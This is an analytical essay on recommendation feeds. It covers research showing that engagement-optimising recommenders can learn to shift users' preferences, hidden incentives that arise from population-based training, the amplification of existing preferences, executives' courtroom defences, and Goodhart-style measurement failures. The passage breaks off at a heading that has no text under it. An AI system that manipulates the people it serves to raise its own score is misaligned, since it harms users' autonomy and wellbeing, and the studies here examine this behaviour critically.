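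The recommender that planned ahead moved the population's tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted recommender had a similar but much weaker effect. The researchers then scored the items people chose in three ways: by their tastes at the time, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the feed had offered items at random.

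| Chosen items scored by | Short-sighted | Planning | Planning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31%, but the items people chose were worth nothing to them when judged by their starting tastes. An engagement dashboard would show only the first row, where the planning system looks like the best of the three.

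The last column shows what happened when Carroll and colleagues penalised preference shifts. They trained the recommender on the sum of all three scores, so that it lost points whenever it moved people towards items that neither their starting tastes nor their random-feed tastes would have favoured. The penalty worked without a definition of a good change of taste, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this loss slight, but it is almost 30%, enough to matter to a company that depends on advertising, and it leaves the penalised system with less engagement than the short-sighted one.

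The choice of baseline is also debatable. Carroll and colleagues use the random feed to approximate how tastes would change "naturally", without a recommender. But people don't normally develop their tastes by seeing things at random, because friends, parents and radio stations all select what they pass on. Scoring a feed by its users' starting tastes also has a problem, since it penalises a feed that introduces a teenager to jazz. The researchers agree that a system should not try to freeze people's preferences.

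A company can't look up its users' true preferences, so in practice it would have to rely on the model's guesses. When Carroll and colleagues tested this, the penalised system correctly scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the model gave the unpenalised system a combined score of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Such an audit might identify the safer of two feeds and still badly understate how much the other shifts its users' preferences.

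### Incentives that short-sighted training can miss

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training a feed only on immediate responses can fail to prevent manipulation. Their example is a feed whose makers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Such a feed can improve by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that prediction becomes easier. It could even drive away people who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the audience hidden because a system that learns only from the response to the current item normally can't detect the benefit.

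They tested whether the incentive stayed hidden by using a simple game that each learner plays against its past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point on the next turn. A learner that maximises only its score on the present turn should never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Short-sighted learners now often cooperated, because copies that happened to have cooperated earlier scored well and were kept. Selection among the learners had much the same effect as planning ahead, though no single learner did so.

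The same thing happened on a simulated news site, where putting an article at the top of the page raised readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners from one audience to another, so that none would benefit from its own past influence. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

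Companies do something loosely similar when they test several versions of a feed for a month and keep the one that people use most. They compare far fewer versions than the experiment did, so the selection is weaker. But a company could still end up with the version that changed its users most profitably, even if each version predicts only immediate clicks.

### More clicks, fewer favourites

When a new algorithm gets more clicks, it may match people's preferences better, or it may be better at exploiting lapses in their judgement. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tried to separate these explanations. Each simulated user first rated every item separately, without a recommender, which gave the researchers a list of that user's favourites. They then measured total clicks and the share that went to favourites. If clicks rose while that share fell, they treated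 the gain as manipulation.

One of their simulations used the well-known decoy effect. Suppose a traveller slightly prefers a fast, expensive train to a slow, cheap bus. Adding a second bus that is slower and more expensive than the first makes the first look like better value, and more people take it. An algorithm that arranges the whole list at once can learn to place the decoy where it increases clicks the most. The traveller's tastes don't change, so this is closer to Williams and Harris's complaint than to Russell's argument.

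Zhu and colleagues also built simulated users from the logs of real search queries. When they ranked items by users' own initial ratings, users clicked on 19.6% of items, and 84% of those clicks went to favourites. When they ranked purely for clicks, the click rate rose to 23.2% and the share going to favourites fell to 55%. These differences are large, but both strategies were idealised, with access to the users' true ratings or behaviour. The results were much closer for algorithms a company might actually use. The one that arranged whole lists had a click rate of 20.3%, with 73% of clicks going to favourites, compared with 20.1% and 75% for a simpler one.

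In another simulation, as in the comedy example, a strategy that planned ahead at first got fewer clicks than one that followed users' initial interests, but got more from the tenth round on. Under the planning strategy, 28% of clicks went to users' original favourites, against 67% under the other. However, the planning strategy gained by moving people towards topics with better items, which used up less of their limited time and patience. By this measure, a feed that moved someone from pranks to good documentaries would count as manipulative.

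Zhu and colleagues measured the shift in users' preferences on a scale from 0 (the user's list of favourites is unchanged) to 1 (the list is completely different). With users modelled on a games company's player records, a strategy trained purely for clicks produced a shift of 0.77. But a strategy that always followed users' initial preferences produced 0.65, so most of the change would have happened without any attempt to steer.

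### The users were invented

All the users in these studies were simulated. Zhu and colleagues write that "real users" can be manipulated, but their users were models, some of them fitted to real records. In each case where tastes shifted, the researchers had written in or learned a rule for how exposure changes people, and then showed that software could exploit it. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentives, and that real settings may differ. These studies show that the mechanism is coherent, but measuring its strength on TikTok requires experiments on real users.

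The other part of the objection is that Russell's argument applies only to software rewarded for clicks far in the future, while many deployed feeds mainly predict what a person will do with the item in front of them. In the comedy example, such a feed would keep showing varied comedy forever.

Developments since 2025 do not settle how widely this objection applies. X's 2026 code and Kuaishou's OneRec both rely mainly on predicted responses to single items, as the objection says. Kuaishou's earlier system for bringing people back sooner is much closer to what Russell has in mind. The celebrity bedtime videos showed that a temporary change to a feed can have effects that continue after it ends, but in that case the software had probably detected a preference that people already had.

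### Short-sighted feeds can shift tastes too

The usual reply to the objection is that a feed can change people without planning to. Suppose the viewer in the comedy example starts out liking shock comedy slightly more, at 0.61 instead of 0.5. The system that looks one clip ahead now shows shock comedy first. This raises the value of shock comedy, so the system shows more of it, and the value climbs to 0.9. Exploration can have the same result. If the feed shows the original viewer three shock clips as a test, the value of shock comedy reaches 0.65, and the feed never shows varied comedy again.

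Facebook researchers worked out a general version of this. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that does no planning at all. It gives each item a score s, turns the score into a predicted chance that the person will like the item, and corrects itself after each response. The person, meanwhile, drifts a little towards items with positive scores and away from items with negative ones:

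true chance of liking = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here σ(s) is the system's prediction, γ measures how impressionable the person is from 0 to 1, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift r(s) is strongest for moderate scores, on the assumption that people with no interest in something, or a settled opinion of it, don't change much.

For someone with γ = 0.5 and a prank with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that they will like the prank, but the true chance is 79%. The system raises the score to correct the error. By the time the score reaches 1, the prediction has risen to 73%, but the true chance has risen to 85%. The prediction stays too low because the person's taste keeps shifting in the same direction as the corrections. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items are varied enough, the process has only one resting point, where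 the scores give no indication of what the person likes. Even a slight leaning in any direction starts the process again.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people like items with positive scores a bit more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores a bit less. The model doesn't include boredom. Someone who has watched dozens of prank videos in a week may be tired of them, and a rule that allowed for this could give quite a different result. In the model, more impressionable people also drift faster, so the same feed could have little effect on most users and a large effect on a few.

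In the simulations, a user who leaned towards objectionable items became steadily more likely to receive them, even when they made up only 0.1% of a catalogue of 100,000. Ordinary items that resembled the objectionable ones led the system to recommend them. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, suggest removing objectionable items for everyone or showing fewer of them to the people affected. Updating the system's model of the user more slowly also helped in the simulations.

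This accusation is weaker than Russell's. A feed of this kind exaggerates whatever leaning a person already has, but it doesn't tend to push people towards predictable tastes or towards the change that increases engagement most. The difference may not matter much to the prank viewer, who gets a year of pranks either way. It matters more for remedies, because a company that stopped its feed from planning ahead would still have the problem.

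Facebook also tested a remedy on real users. The researchers picked people who had seen a lot of borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. It had made up, on average, more than a quarter of the videos they saw over a week. For 37,000 of these people, Facebook multiplied the score of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks. It left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. The treated group saw less and less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

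Kalimeris and colleagues take this as evidence that echo chambers can give people a bad experience. It does show that the feed had been offering these people more borderline videos than was good even for engagement. But the experiment counted only views and interactions, not what people liked before or after. The feed may have drawn them into a taste they were glad to lose, or they may never have cared much for these videos and watched them because they kept turning up.

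## The view that feeds give people what they want

Defenders of feeds could cite Facebook's experiment with borderline nudity in their favour, since it relied on people's likes and comments. A survey would have been less useful, because few people would tell a stranger how much they enjoy such content. On this view, feeds are right to rely on what people do, since that is usually the best evidence of what they want.

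### The companies' own case

Mark Zuckerberg stated this view in February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over a young woman's claim that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Fortune (2026) quotes his "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable, "because it's useful to them". According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), he also asked why anyone having a bad experience would "keep using the product".

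The woman's lawyer showed jurors internal milestones that had daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes a person in 2023 to 46 in 2026. According to the Daily Journal, Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable. He said Meta had once set its teams goals for time spent but had since dropped them to focus on "utility and value". That decision makes most sense if people can spend more time on an app without getting more value from it, as Meta's critics say. Defector reports that Zuckerberg was also asked whether people use things more when they are addictive. Time spent would rise whether an app became more valuable or more addictive, so it can't show which happened.

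Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, conceded more. He denied that anyone can be clinically addicted to the app but accepted that there is "problematic use", which he defined as "spending more time than they feel good about" (Luciano-Adams, 2026). According to Newser's *Instagram Boss*, he said that this "definitely happens", and that profiting from decisions that harm people's wellbeing is not in Meta's interest. Mosseri and his critics therefore agree that people like the prank viewer exist, but disagree about how many there are and who is responsible.

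The other companies have mostly issued denials. After the jury found against both firms, Google called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site". When the European Commission provisionally found TikTok's design addictive, the company called the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). But Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told jurors in another trial that Meta consistently put profit before safety and concentrated on how often and how long people used its products (Fortune, 2026). Executives defending lawsuits have an obvious reason to believe that feeds give people what they want, so that view needs better support than their word.

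### Why trust behaviour over surveys

Telling a researcher that you would like more documentaries takes little effort, but watching one takes an hour, so people who watch them probably do want them. People also tend to give survey answers that sound respectable.

*Making Sense of TikTok* (Mouritsen, 2026), a doctoral study of Danes aged 15 to 29, contains a possible example. In 2022, 24 users donated parts of the records they had requested from TikTok, and Mouritsen analysed 1,200 videos that the app had shown them. In 2024 she interviewed 24 other users and had them pick words to describe what they watched. Thirteen picked "news", yet news had been absent from the 1,200 videos. Mouritsen suggests that news may have spread on TikTok in the meantime, or that people mention it because it seems meaningful or socially acceptable. The comparison can't show which explanation is right because the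 two groups were different people, studied two years apart.

Ideas about what is respectable may also influence what people regret. By 2024 Danes had heard a lot about the dangers of TikTok, and a national media council had accused it of manipulating users into staying longer. Several of Mouritsen's interviewees thought the app had damaged their brains or their concentration. She thinks it reasonable to assume that public portrayals of digital media had partly shaped these beliefs. Newspaper articles about people who watch too many videos might likewise have contributed to the prank viewer's morning regret.

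This explanation has limits. Of the same 24 interviewees, 22 chose "entertaining" to describe TikTok and 20 chose "fun". Eighteen chose "addicting", so at least 16 chose both "entertaining" and "addicting". People who were mainly trying to sound respectable would probably have been less open about enjoying TikTok.

### Comedy that no editor would pick

Suppose a comedian makes jokes about drainage that delight one person in 2,000. A town of 100,000 people contains 50 potential fans, and no television scheduler would give up an evening slot for them. An app with 400 million daily users has 200,000, and it can find them even if they never search for drainage jokes. A bad guess wastes only a second or two of a viewer's time, so the app can take chances that a scheduler can't. NZCity compares TikTok comedians to street buskers, who play to whoever is passing and find out at once whether anyone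 will stop.

Mouritsen's sample gives some idea of the variety that results.

| Type of video | Number out of 1,200 |
|---|---|
| Daily life, such as vlogs and stories | 339 |
| Performance, such as dancing, lip-syncing and sketches | 307 |
| Clips from television, film and other sources | 210 |
| Self-expression, such as reactions | 144 |
| Instruction, such as recipes | 106 |
| Advertising | 83 |
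| Videos about TikTok itself | 11 |

Many of these types had a comic tone. But Mouritsen also found that many videos repeated a template, such as a sound or dance move that thousands of people copy. TikTok seems to offer a much wider range of performers than television does, but a less impressive range of forms. Her count doesn't show how many of the videos came from small creators, or whether the people who received them were pleased.

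### Choosing not to choose

Mouritsen's interviewees mostly described TikTok as something that happens to them. They said they "get" videos that the algorithm "sends" or "shows" them, and one compared it to broadcast television "on turbo". Mouritsen and her supervisor, Pia Majbritt Jensen, call this experience of leaning back while the feed keeps going "algorithmic flow".

In Mouritsen's reading, users had spent years training their feeds by liking some videos and swiping past others, and could now relax and enjoy the results. They also liked not having to decide what to watch, as they would have to on Netflix. *Algorithmic Interaction Ritual Chains on TikTok*, Bazan Royuela's ethnography from Lund University, similarly treats scrolling as a negotiation between users and the feed over what suits them. People also hand over small decisions when they put on the radio or let a friend order for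 the table, and they usually aren't criticised for it.

The content may be trivial, but adults are entitled to trivial pleasures. Mouritsen cites research by Owens which found that teenagers deliberately watch pointless "brain rot" videos as a rest from the pressure to be productive. Someone who calls this time wasted is criticising their taste, which is a different complaint from manipulation. Defenders think critics often confuse the two and end up treating adults as unable to decide how to spend their evenings. This argument is strong for adults, but it helps the companies less in court, where most of the recent cases are about children.

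Enjoyment and compulsion were hard to separate in the interviews. A 29-year-old who had chosen both "addicting" and "relaxing" explained that her mind was always busy and TikTok let her switch it off, which was also why she kept reaching for it. Mouritsen did not try to establish whether anyone was clinically addicted, and she supplied most of the words interviewees chose from. Her interviewees were all current users who had volunteered, and they came from one country. She is also an enthusiastic TikTok user who argues for a less alarmed approach, although she reports the complaints at length.

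### Learning something from a bad recommendation

In the conference talk *Algorithmic fun*, Flohrs makes a more ambitious claim for the feed. She starts from the incongruity theory of humour, which says that a joke breaks an expectation and the listener then makes sense of the break. TikTok users expect their feed to reflect their tastes. When a video doesn't seem to fit, they can dismiss it as a mistake. Flohrs argues that if they instead realise it does fit, in a way they hadn't noticed, they have learned something about themselves.

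The prank viewer might be baffled to receive a video of a man restoring an antique lock, watch all of it, and realise that what they enjoy in pranks is the careful preparation. This probably happens now and then, but Flohrs offers no data on how often, and Mouritsen's interviews suggest that it is unusual. When a video didn't suit her interviewees, they tended to scroll on and expect the algorithm to correct itself. One 16-year-old said "it'll fix it for me".

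If the viewer comes to love lock restoration after the tenth such video, the feed may have discovered a taste or created one, and the experience could feel the same to them either way. A surprising video might be the start of either the self-knowledge Flohrs describes or the manipulation Russell describes.

### Radio addicts and other precedents

Defenders also point out that people made the same complaints about earlier media. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with a 1941 study by the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who examined hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, which many of them consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The number of radios in America had grown from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. Eighteenth-century critics had similarly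 worried about addiction to novels.

The psychologist Orben describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians take up the alarm but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they treat each technology as unlike the last. Their results come too late to guide policy, and by then people are worried about a newer technology. During the panic over television, a US task force named violent programmes as a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned against playing down television's effects merely because the research lacked statistically validated proof.

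This history is a good reason to discount alarm as evidence, because a worried public and a confident paediatrician would probably exist whether or not feeds were harmful. But it does not show that feeds are harmless, or even that radio was. People may have stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, not because anyone had proved Preston wrong. A radio station also sent every house the same drama and could not adjust it to the child who found it hardest to switch off. Defenders of feeds have better support in studies that measured the effects of feeds directly and found them small or absent.

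The companies would find it awkward to cite Orben in their defence. In a later report in *Science*, summarised by the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University warn that research moves too slowly for governments and society to hold technology companies to account.

### The button that teenagers didn't press

Behaviour reveals a preference only if the person could easily have chosen otherwise. Instagram's Take a Break feature, introduced in December 2021, illustrates this problem. It suggests that teenagers pause after using the app for a set time, but they had to turn it on themselves. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of them used it, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

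Mosseri had to explain this figure in August 2026 in Oakland, California, where four states accuse Meta of designing its apps to hook children. "Most teens didn't want it," he said (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). This is the revealed-preference argument, which infers that teens didn't want reminders from the fact that hardly any took them when they were available.

The figure may show only that few people change their settings. Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, testified that the company knew fewer people would use the feature if it was off by default. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team, said his team had wanted to turn it on automatically for younger teenagers but did not get approval. The reason he gave was that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over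 safety feature*). Those metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products. If teenagers had firmly wanted to keep scrolling, they would have dismissed the reminders and the metrics would hardly have moved.

Instagram turned the reminders on by default for teenagers in September 2024, after the states had sued. That doesn't show what teenagers want either, because inertia now helps keep the reminders on. Mosseri had also reported that more than 90% of those who turned the reminders on kept them on, but these were the few who had sought them out. A fairer test would make every teenager choose between on and off, with neither preselected. Autoplay raises the same doubt about inertia.

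Defenders can reply that people don't need to find a setting to close an app. They can also delete it, and many who delete it come back. Five of Mouritsen's 24 interviewees had deleted TikTok at some point, and another 14 had considered it, mainly because they thought they spent too much time on it. All but two of the 24 were using it daily when she met them. A 26-year-old said she missed the app's ideas about food, work and books while she was without it. Her account is the best kind of evidence for the defence, because she had stepped away, thought about what she was missing and decided the app did her some good.

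Other returns are harder to interpret. Some interviewees feared that TikTok had harmed their concentration, but kept it because they had come to rely on it to unwind. A person can keep wanting one more video all evening without endorsing how they spent the evening. Researchers have modelled this conflict formally. Mouritsen's sample leaves out anyone who quit for good, so it can't show how common it is to return.

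A 25-year-old told Mouritsen that he opened TikTok partly to see what his friends had sent and send something back. His behaviour shows that he prefers using TikTok to being the only one of his friends who doesn't. He might still prefer that they all gave it up, but he can't express that preference by deleting the app on his own.

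## The view that feeds measure the wrong thing

The 25-year-old who keeps TikTok because his friends use it may be rational, but his daily visits are a poor guide to what he wants. Some researchers think most complaints about feeds result from measurement errors like this. On their view, a well-meaning company can leave people's tastes unchanged and still build a feed they regret using, because it chose a poor measure of value and pursued it very effectively.

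*What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), by Jonathan Stray (University of California, Berkeley), Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani, argues that watching people's choices can't reveal what they want or what is best for them. Smitha Milli, whose audits of X asked users whether they wanted the posts it had picked, takes a similar position. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled the idea mathematically. These researchers overlap with those who worry about manipulation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for instance, worked on preference shifts with Carroll and colleagues and co-wrote *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) with Stray.

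In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen made the same point about choices in general. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies it to feeds, where two people may watch the same pranks and each wish for something different instead.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. The paper's model assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so advertising doesn't cause any of the problems the paper describes.

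Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". If it appeals, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes up time the person could have spent on something else, which has value W. The reflective self decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account the risk of getting stuck there.

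A session therefore has two parts. The person first watches items they are glad to see, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and gains v − W from each. Once their interest has run out, they go on watching until an item fails to catch the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Added together:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

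average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose a prank is worth 3 points to the viewer while they are interested, spending that minute asleep is worth 1, and they have an 80% chance of staying interested after each prank. These values stay fixed while the pranks' moreishness varies.

| Moreishness (p) | Pranks watched | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
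| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the viewer stops opening the app) |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, the session almost triples in length and loses nine-tenths of its value. The value reaches zero when p is about 0.91, and beyond that the viewer quits. A company that looked only at session length would see steady improvement until the viewer suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the longest sessions leave the viewer with no net value.

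An average session of 14 pranks could also be a sign of a very good feed. If the pranks had no moreishness but kept the viewer's interest with a probability of about 0.93, sessions would still average 14 items but would be worth 28 points instead of 1.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that grips people may also be more enjoyable. If each prank's value were 3 + p instead of 3, the viewer would do best with p at about 0.55, where a session is worth 11.5 points. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when no impulse is involved, as when someone watches a long series of instructional videos but needed only one short one. But Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement serves people nearly as well as possible if nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value.

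The model is better at explaining why people wish they had stopped sooner than why they wish they had never started. Its reflective self knows roughly what a session will be worth and stays away if that value is negative. If the prank viewer regrets the whole evening every morning and still returns every night, something else must explain it, such as habit or misplaced optimism about stopping early. The model leaves out habit and assumes that the content doesn't change as the person watches. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) replaces the on-off switch between the selves with a choice based on a weighted mix of how much an item enriches people and how much it tempts them.

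### Regret and the time people meant to spend

If the two-self model is roughly right, regret should depend on the unwanted part of a session, not its total length. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 people about 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The gap between how long people meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration did (standardised coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers put both into one analysis, the coefficient for duration fell to 0.18.

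The sample was small and consisted mostly of undergraduates who used social media heavily. Participants also reported the gap and the regret themselves, so someone already annoyed about an evening may have exaggerated how far they overran. But Ahmed and colleagues cite a study by Lukoff and others of 86,402 sessions of app use, in which a session's duration did not predict how meaningful or how problematic it felt.

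A platform could use the same idea to learn about its own content. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay, or inserting a break and seeing who leaves, since a person who is still interested will carry on afterwards. If turning on autoplay increased viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip would probably be more moreish.

### Watch time as a target

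Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. YouTube has the best-documented history of this problem. In 2012, it moved from clicks to watch time. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old method to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped past it. Views immediately dropped by 20%, and the company accepted the loss.

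In August 2012 YouTube told video makers that more watching was a sign that viewers were "happier with the content they've found". YouTube also reported in the post that some makers were already shortening their videos to improve the share that people finished, while others were padding them to collect more minutes, and warned that neither trick would necessarily work. By 2021 the company had changed its mind about the measure. Its engineer Cristos Goodrow wrote in an account of the recommendation system that "not all watchtime is equal", and recalled staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings other viewers would give.

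Padding is only part of the problem, because a measure can fail even if nobody tries to game it. A feed searches an enormous catalogue for the highest predicted watch time, and the videos it picks will include an unusual number for which watch time overstates the value, such as those that keep viewers waiting for a payoff that never comes. In a random handful of videos, by contrast, the ones people watch longest may well be the ones they value most. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a simulated example, which shows only that this kind of failure can happen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across possible algorithms, but the algorithm that scored highest on the measure did very badly on the goal.

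Better evidence comes from inside the companies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Companies typically test a change to a feed for a week or two before deciding whether to keep it, and some effects reverse after that. Facebook once removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases a two-week test would have favoured the feed that was worse by the company's own standards, even if nobody wanted to exploit users.

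Surveys have their own weaknesses. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers correlated at only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Several participants said that users rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, and that asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value" (PPC Land).

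### Thirteen recommenders and a scale of depth

Researchers can also try to measure the content directly. In *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored about 150,000 short videos for depth, from 0 to 6. A video that mainly offers humour, emotion or spectacle gets 0. An isolated opinion gets 1, an explained idea 2 and a demonstrated method 3. The top three levels go to videos that explain how something works, weigh evidence, or build a general principle that viewers could use elsewhere.

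Five people from computer science and psychology scored a sample by hand. The researchers chose the AI model that best matched these scores, Qwen3.7-Max, which gave the same score 78% of the time. It rated the rest from captions, category labels and speech transcripts, without seeing the videos. The researchers then trained 13 recommender systems on a week of records from 10,000 users of a short-video platform, and tested how many held-back videos from the users' histories appeared in each system's top 20 suggestions.

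| System | Held-back videos found | Average depth (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Best at finding the videos (MGCN) | 2.65% | 6.89 |
| Deepest suggestions (FITMM) | 2.41% | 7.59 |
| Shallowest suggestions (BM3) | 2.41% | 6.70 |
| Random choice | 0.02% | 6.59 |

The systems predicted behaviour around a hundred times better than chance but were hardly better than chance at finding deep videos. All 13 chose slightly deeper videos than random selection did, although four chose shallower ones on a smaller version of the data. These figures don't support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that recommenders consistently favour shallow videos. The catalogue itself was shallow, and the recommendations reflected that. Feeds could still be responsible for the shallow catalogue if years of ranking had taught people which videos to make, but one week of records can't show whether this happened.

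The score has further problems as a measure of value. Videos with too little speech to judge counted as 0, so a silent demonstration of joinery could score the same as a dance clip. Comedy that mainly aims to amuse also gets 0, however clever it is. The study tested research systems on old records, not working feeds, and did not ask the 10,000 users which videos they were glad to have seen. It does show that predicting more accurately what people watch doesn't make recommendations deeper. Anyone who wants a deeper feed will have to select for depth deliberately, and will first have to explain why viewers should have it.

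### Who decides what people would want

A platform that replaced watch time with this depth score would replace the prank viewer's pranks with finance lectures without asking the viewer. Critics suspect that "considered preferences" are often just what researchers think people ought to like. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines them as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Nobody has observed those choices, and someone has to decide how much self-control is enough. Under the two-self model, the reflective self's preferences count as the real ones by assumption. In a footnote to *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Raghavan and the economist Jens Ludwig concede that "we cannot ever hope to measure true preferences".

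Asking users doesn't remove the worry, because whoever writes the question can influence the answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. People's reflective preferences may also be unfinished. Barua, Wang and Zhang (*Compass*, 2026) built a tool for drawing out these preferences, and they think people form them gradually and keep revising them.

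Joe Edelman, of the School for Social Design, replies that people do know best, but that their revealed preferences don't settle what they value. On this account, the remedy is to collect better information from people rather than overrule them. Ranking by engagement isn't neutral either. When the prank viewer wants one thing at midnight and another in the morning, a feed that learns only from watching always follows the midnight preference. The viewer could try to retrain the feed by starting each evening with a documentary, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) explains why this is hard. The reflective self picks where to start, but the impulsive self determines how long the person stays, and the platform benefits from the longer stay.

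This reply is convincing for modest measures. A feed could ask viewers at nine o'clock how long they meant to watch, then stop after that time unless they chose to continue, without needing a theory of their true selves. The reply is much weaker for a score like content depth, which contains no information from the viewer. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether satisfying preferences is a sound justification for recommender systems. If they are right, satisfying a better kind of preference won't be enough to justify these systems.

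### Evidence that would separate the three views

Russell's version of the manipulation argument requires people's tastes to change in the direction that raises engagement. In the two-self model, the viewer likes pranks exactly as much after a year as on the first night. An experiment that assigned people to different feeds and measured their tastes before and after could therefore distinguish the two explanations. It would do less to separate the measurement view from the complaint by Williams and Harris, because both concern people who stay longer than they intended and they disagree mostly about blame.

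The case for feeds would be stronger if people endorsed their long sessions afterwards, or if rankings built on better measures left them no happier, and there is already some evidence in its favour. Staff at the workshop agreed that most ranking changes barely change users' overall satisfaction, and that people return less often to a chronological feed. In the two-self model, though, people keep returning as long as a session is worth more than nothing to them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and others in which personalised rankings left customers substantially better off than a plain list of bestsellers, although the gains were uneven. People usually think more about a purchase than a swipe, so the result may not apply to feeds.

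The strongest support for the measurement view would be evidence that ranking a feed by what people endorse afterwards shortens their sessions and leaves them more satisfied, without changing their tastes. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey-based predictions was associated with higher long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. If this is true, companies have a commercial reason to improve their measures. If better measures would instead reduce their income, it becomes harder to call the problem an innocent mistake once a company knows that its measure promotes content people regret viewing and keeps it for the money.

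## Do feeds change what people find funny?

Someone who has watched pranks in their feed for a year may laugh at videos they wouldn't have found funny before. This might be because the feed has become better at finding pranks that suit them, or because pranksters have learned to make videos that do well in feeds. The likes and laughing comments under each prank might also make it seem funnier. Or the viewer's taste might have changed, in which case they would also laugh at a prank they came across elsewhere, without likes or comments.

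The evidence for these explanations varies a lot. Feeds plainly select which jokes people see. Experiments show that other people's reactions can alter how funny a joke seems, though mostly by a modest amount and over an hour or two in a laboratory. The evidence that comedians adapt their jokes to the metrics is indirect. There is hardly any evidence of lasting changes in taste, which Russell's argument requires.

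### Ranking jokes without understanding them

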